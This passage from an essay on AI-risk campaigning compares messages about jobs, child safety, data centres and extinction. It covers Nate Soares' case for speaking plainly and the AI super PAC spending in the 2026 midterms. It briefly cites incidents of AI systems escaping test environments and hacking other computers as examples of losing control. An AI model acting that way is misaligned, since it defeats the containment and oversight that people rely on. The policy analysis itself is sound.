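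They also call the step "contingent". Lawmakers could stop at age limits, parental controls or a symbolic ban, which would calm the public without creating any capacity to oversee dangerous systems. The likelihood of this depends on which harm a campaign picks, because people ask for remedies that fit their complaint.

| Near harm | A remedy people might ask for | What the remedy does about catastrophic risk |
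|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Retraining or guaranteed work | Nothing |
| Chatbots that harm children | Age limits and parental controls | Very little |
| Chatbots that harm children | Tests before release | Helps if the tests also cover dangerous abilities |
| Data centres that raise electricity bills | Local bans, or making companies pay | Slows construction in some places |
| AI systems that break into other computers | Containment rules and independent tests | Deals with part of the same problem |

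Messages about jobs did best in Seismic's message test but have the weakest link to catastrophe. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, around three-quarters supported guaranteed jobs for people laid off because of AI, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. A government could provide that guarantee in full without testing any AI systems.

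Nobody has measured how much different campaigns affect the chance or content of new AI laws, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a campaign about jobs raises the chance of a new AI law by 10 percentage points, and one in five such laws requires independent testing. The campaign then raises the chance of a testing law by 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. If a campaign about losing control of AI raises the chance of a law by only 4 points, but three in four of those laws require testing, it raises the chance of a testing law by 4 × 0.75 = 3 points. The jobs campaign would do better only if more than 30% of the laws it brought about required testing.

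One early case went badly. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal ban on building data centres until Congress had made AI "safe and effective", shared out its profits and protected people from higher electricity prices. *AI populism's safety problem*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, criticises the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective" and for having no plan for an international treaty. Sanders talked about extinction at length when announcing the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. The article also cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who expects environmental and labour groups to prevail over safety advocates whenever their aims conflict, because those groups have bigger lobbies and more voters. It still concludes that populist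 anger may be the only way to get extinction worries heard.

### State the fear of extinction plainly

Nate Soares recommends against tailoring in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay written shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. He thinks that anyone who fears extinction from AI should say so often and to everybody, including people in government.

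Soares argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so someone who brings up extinction apologetically teaches them that the idea is embarrassing. Soares sees no reason to apologise, since Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and leading researchers have said there is a real problem. Listeners may already be more worried than the speaker expects. At one dinner, the boldest thing Soares could get other guests to say was that AI might help Iranians to make nuclear material. An elected official at the table replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and could start within three years.

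Soares also thinks that softened warnings make people suspicious, and cites SB 1047, a failed Californian bill, as an example. Roughly, the bill required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped to write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares noticed instead that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance discussed AI regulation as a burden in the race with China or a gift to established companies. He thinks it is understandable that they did not see extinction as the subject, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the evidence fits both his explanation and his friend's.

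The evidence that plain speaking works comes from requests for endorsements of the book. The authors approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. This shows that some influential people will take the whole argument seriously when they read it at length, but it is much weaker evidence about how strangers respond when they glance at a leaflet. Soares' friend pointed out that success in 2025 doesn't mean the same approach would have worked in 2023.

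A commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* suggested that being unashamed is mostly a form of confidence. If so, someone who speaks confidently about jobs would benefit just as much, and the point about embarrassment is no reason to prefer one subject over another.

The public is more open to the idea that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival than the message test suggests. Between 60% and 65% of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio agreed with it, including a majority of Republicans in each state. The study reported in Mousicos (2026), *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, found that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. The better objection to speaking plainly is about priorities, which was the reason people gave most often for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

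Speaking plainly also requires people to stick to their own estimates of the risk. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in twenty would be exaggerating if they told voters that AI will kill everyone.

### Start from something that has already happened

A campaigner can avoid choosing between present and future harms by starting with a real incident and explaining what it could lead to. The reasoning is that people judge risks by the examples they can remember, and that a small failure makes a larger one of the same kind easier to believe. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly advise campaigners to present each near-term harm as evidence that AI needs general rules. Engagious tried this approach in August with a script describing the Hugging Face incident, and listeners found the risk of losing control of AI more plausible.

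How well an incident illustrates catastrophic AI risk depends on how much it resembles the catastrophe. An AI system that escapes its test environment and hacks other computers has got out of control on a small scale. The case of a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager shows only that a company released a harmful product. A campaigner who goes straight from that case to human extinction is asking the audience to accept a connection that the case doesn't support.

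Even a good example of an AI incident can reassure people, since somebody usually notices and stops the system. The campaigner then has to explain why a more capable system would be harder to stop, which takes as much explaining as a plain warning. The incident makes people more willing to listen, but they still need the explanation.

The speaker probably matters too. One reader of the Transformer article argued that people believe Sanders's warnings about extinction because he is clearly not promoting technology companies and has taken the public's worries about energy bills seriously. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the reaction of the conservatives in Engagious' first round, who were unimpressed by warnings from the heads of AI companies.

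### One message that names who is responsible

A campaign that sends everyone the same message avoids sending anyone the wrong version, and Diffusion's ratings suggest that it would lose only about one point in 100 by not tailoring. Like Diffusion, AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the AI industry, wants campaigners to name who is responsible. It wants them to treat AI companies as a key opponent of working people and choose issues "rooted in people's liv[es]".

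The best argument against blaming corporate greed for AI risk is that choosing a culprit narrows the choice of remedy. If greedy companies are the problem, fines or taxes look like the answer. But a catastrophe could also come from a well-meaning company, a government, or two countries racing each other, and a campaign that had spent years blaming greed would have trouble explaining that. Blaming greed is also awkward for safety groups that take money from AI companies.

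Anger at an industry spreads easily across parties, but once one party sides with the industry, that party's supporters have a reason to reject the message.

### Talk about power instead of catastrophe

Some critics want speculative risks to get less public attention. AI Now Institute (2025) criticizes talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks. It argues that nobody agrees on what AGI is or when it will arrive, so claims about it are hard to dispute. People nevertheless treat AGI as more urgent than anything else, and the institute asks who benefits from that. It recommends focusing on how AI lets a few companies hoard power. FrameWorks' advice to reassure people about an AI takeover, so that they notice biased systems, has a similar aim.

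The danger can be large even if the term "AGI" is vague, and campaigners can instead talk about particular abilities, such as breaking into computers. A claim can also be true even if companies profit from it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give little support to the worry that warnings of extinction distract individuals from present harms. Lawmakers could still be distracted, but if Leicht is right about the relative size of the lobbies, other issues are more likely to draw their attention away from extinction than the reverse.

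The underlying disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is, which message testing cannot determine. People who think a catastrophe is extremely unlikely have good reason to talk about bias and power, while those who think it quite likely have good reason to talk about catastrophe too.

### What the groups said in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 were the first in which groups with opposing views on AI spent heavily. They spent through super PACs, committees that can raise unlimited money for political advertising independent of candidates. Leading the Future opposes regulation that it thinks would hold back innovation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) calculates that the group had raised $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its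 founders. Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. Public First's advocacy arm has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic, which barred the use of its money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Both networks tailored their advertising to party. Leading the Future gave $20 million each to a committee aimed at Democratic voters and one aimed at Republicans. The Democratic committee's advert for Ben McAdams in Utah said he had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while the Republican committee's advert for Chris Gober in Texas called him a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also ran adverts that seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on the audience. None of the adverts Koltai cites as examples mentions AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted the same omission during the Texas primaries.

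In February, Public First had hoped to make AI a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). On the industry side, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future planned adverts for federal instead of state regulation, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes a statement in which Leading the Future's strategist, Zac Moffatt, promised policies that "protect workers, families, and communities". Both sides can therefore appeal to near-term harms, and a safety campaign that talks only about jobs should expect its opponents to talk about jobs too.

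The Democratic group Tomorrow Together planned to spend $4 million on adverts about AI in four swing districts (Curi, 2026, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*). The adverts attacked Republicans who had voted in 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years. In polls the group commissioned in the four districts, voters were more concerned about the attempt to block state rules than about data centres, and they trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. The polls did not measure whether an advert changed anyone's vote.

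Many candidates campaigned on data centres. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio both used voters' unease about them to help defeat Republican incumbents (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Hardly anyone seems to have campaigned on extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that AI "risks human extinction", but he said it in a victory speech, after the votes were cast (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*). The election therefore offers almost no evidence on whether speaking plainly about extinction wins votes.

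### What the results can be credited to

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won. Public First backed 17 and 10 won. These counts, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, give success rates of 85% and 59%, but they say very little about either group's messages. The number of wins that a group can claim is

credit = W − Σ p_i

where W is the number of its candidates who won, and p_i is the chance that candidate i would have won without its help. If Leading the Future's candidates had an 85% chance on average, about 40.8 of them would have won anyway, and its credit is 0.2 of a seat. If Public First's had a 50% chance, 8.5 would have won anyway, and its credit is 1.5 seats. Luck alone could easily produce 1.5.

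The chances are invented, but the difference between the groups is real. Transformer found that in the March primaries, Leading the Future spent money on candidates who won easily, while Public First mostly backed people in close races. Later, both networks became cautious. They put $50.7 million into the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, by Sledge's analysis. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his primary even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million on the other side. Leading the Future had attacked Bores over a past job at the software company Palantir, so the result is poor evidence about any argument on AI.

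*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together's candidates won all six races in which it spent money. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere. If each candidate already had an 80% chance, all six would win about 26% of the time (0.8^6) even if the group's spending changed no votes. The true figure is probably higher, because a national swing helps all six together.

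Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping shape key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more of them said the same about corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Hashim's view is safer, because a voter who dislikes data centres and also blames the Republicans for prices and a war would have voted the same way without adverts about AI.

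The ballot measures are better evidence, since people were voting on the subject itself. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cautions that 21 of these were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. Even so, they show that a near harm can get people to act against the AI industry, and that the remedy can address only that harm. None of the measures makes a company test its systems, and Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion data centre expansion in Malaysia. A campaigner who wants AI to develop more slowly might still count the measures as a gain. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American capacity.

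### Party division and false alarms

Democrats who attacked the technology industry did so well that McHugh and colleagues describe the backlash against it as "blue", the party's colour. That could make strong AI laws harder to pass. The Senate had ended the attempt to block state regulation in July 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1, so Tomorrow Together turned a question on which nearly every senator agreed into an attack on one party. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans. A Republican president could still veto the bill.

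The losses might also push Republicans the other way. Some conservatives who already distrusted the industry now openly blame the party's alliance with it. Republican voters in the three-state poll also wanted limits on AI, so a campaign still has time to reach them before opposing regulation becomes part of being a Republican. This is a reason to do some tailoring, such as using a conservative speaker or talking about a "kill switch" instead of more regulation, and to avoid tying a warning to one party's attack on the other.

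The other common worry is false alarms. As with nuclear war, the problem is naming a date. Soares' dinner companion said it could start in three years, and anyone who repeats that in public should be ready to explain why it hasn't if 2029 comes and nothing has started. People who lead with near-term harms run the same risk sooner. If a campaign predicts mass unemployment by next summer and it doesn't happen, voters will remember that when the same campaign warns about losing control of AI.

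### When choosing an emphasis becomes misleading

No leaflet can mention everything, so leaving something out is not dishonest in itself. In the model of Carla's attitude to an AI licence, an honest emphasis frame changes how much weight she gives to something true. A frame is misleading if it changes her mind by giving her a false belief, which it can do even if every sentence in it is accurate.

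Ruth, a hypothetical campaigner, is mainly afraid of extinction but speaks only about jobs. If she asks people to support a retraining fund that she believes in, she doesn't mislead them about what they are supporting. If she asks them to support safety tests on AI systems "to protect your jobs", but expects the tests to do nothing for employment, she is deceiving them. They may accept higher prices or slower growth for a benefit she doesn't expect. If she instead cites a near-term harm that the tests would reduce, such as chatbots that harm children, the reason she gives is true.

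Ruth's silence about extinction is still a problem if she thinks it is likely, and the likelier she thinks it is, the harder her silence is to defend. Most people would want to know if a campaigner believed their children could be killed, and would resent learning later that she had judged them unready to hear it. Trippenbach and colleagues could answer that a leaflet is only the start of a conversation. That answer works if Ruth gives her real reasons when asked and publishes them on her website.

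Tailored messages also have to be consistent with one another, because people may compare them. The three leaflets on nuclear weapons are consistent, since a parent and a taxpayer who swapped theirs would find no contradiction. An AI campaign would contradict itself if it told conservatives that a licence would help America beat China and told liberals that the same licence would end the race with China.

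The super PACs' adverts are a subtler case. The claims that McAdams fought MAGA and that Gober is a warrior for it may both be true. But voters who saw both adverts would realise that the people paying for them were interested in AI, which neither advert mentioned. Anybody can compare the adverts in Google's public archive of political advertising, where Koltai found them. Voters also seem to care who is paying. Roughly three-quarters of those in the three-state poll, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate with funding from AI companies' super PACs. A campaign can let readers compare its messages by publishing every version on one page, with its sponsor and its request at the top.
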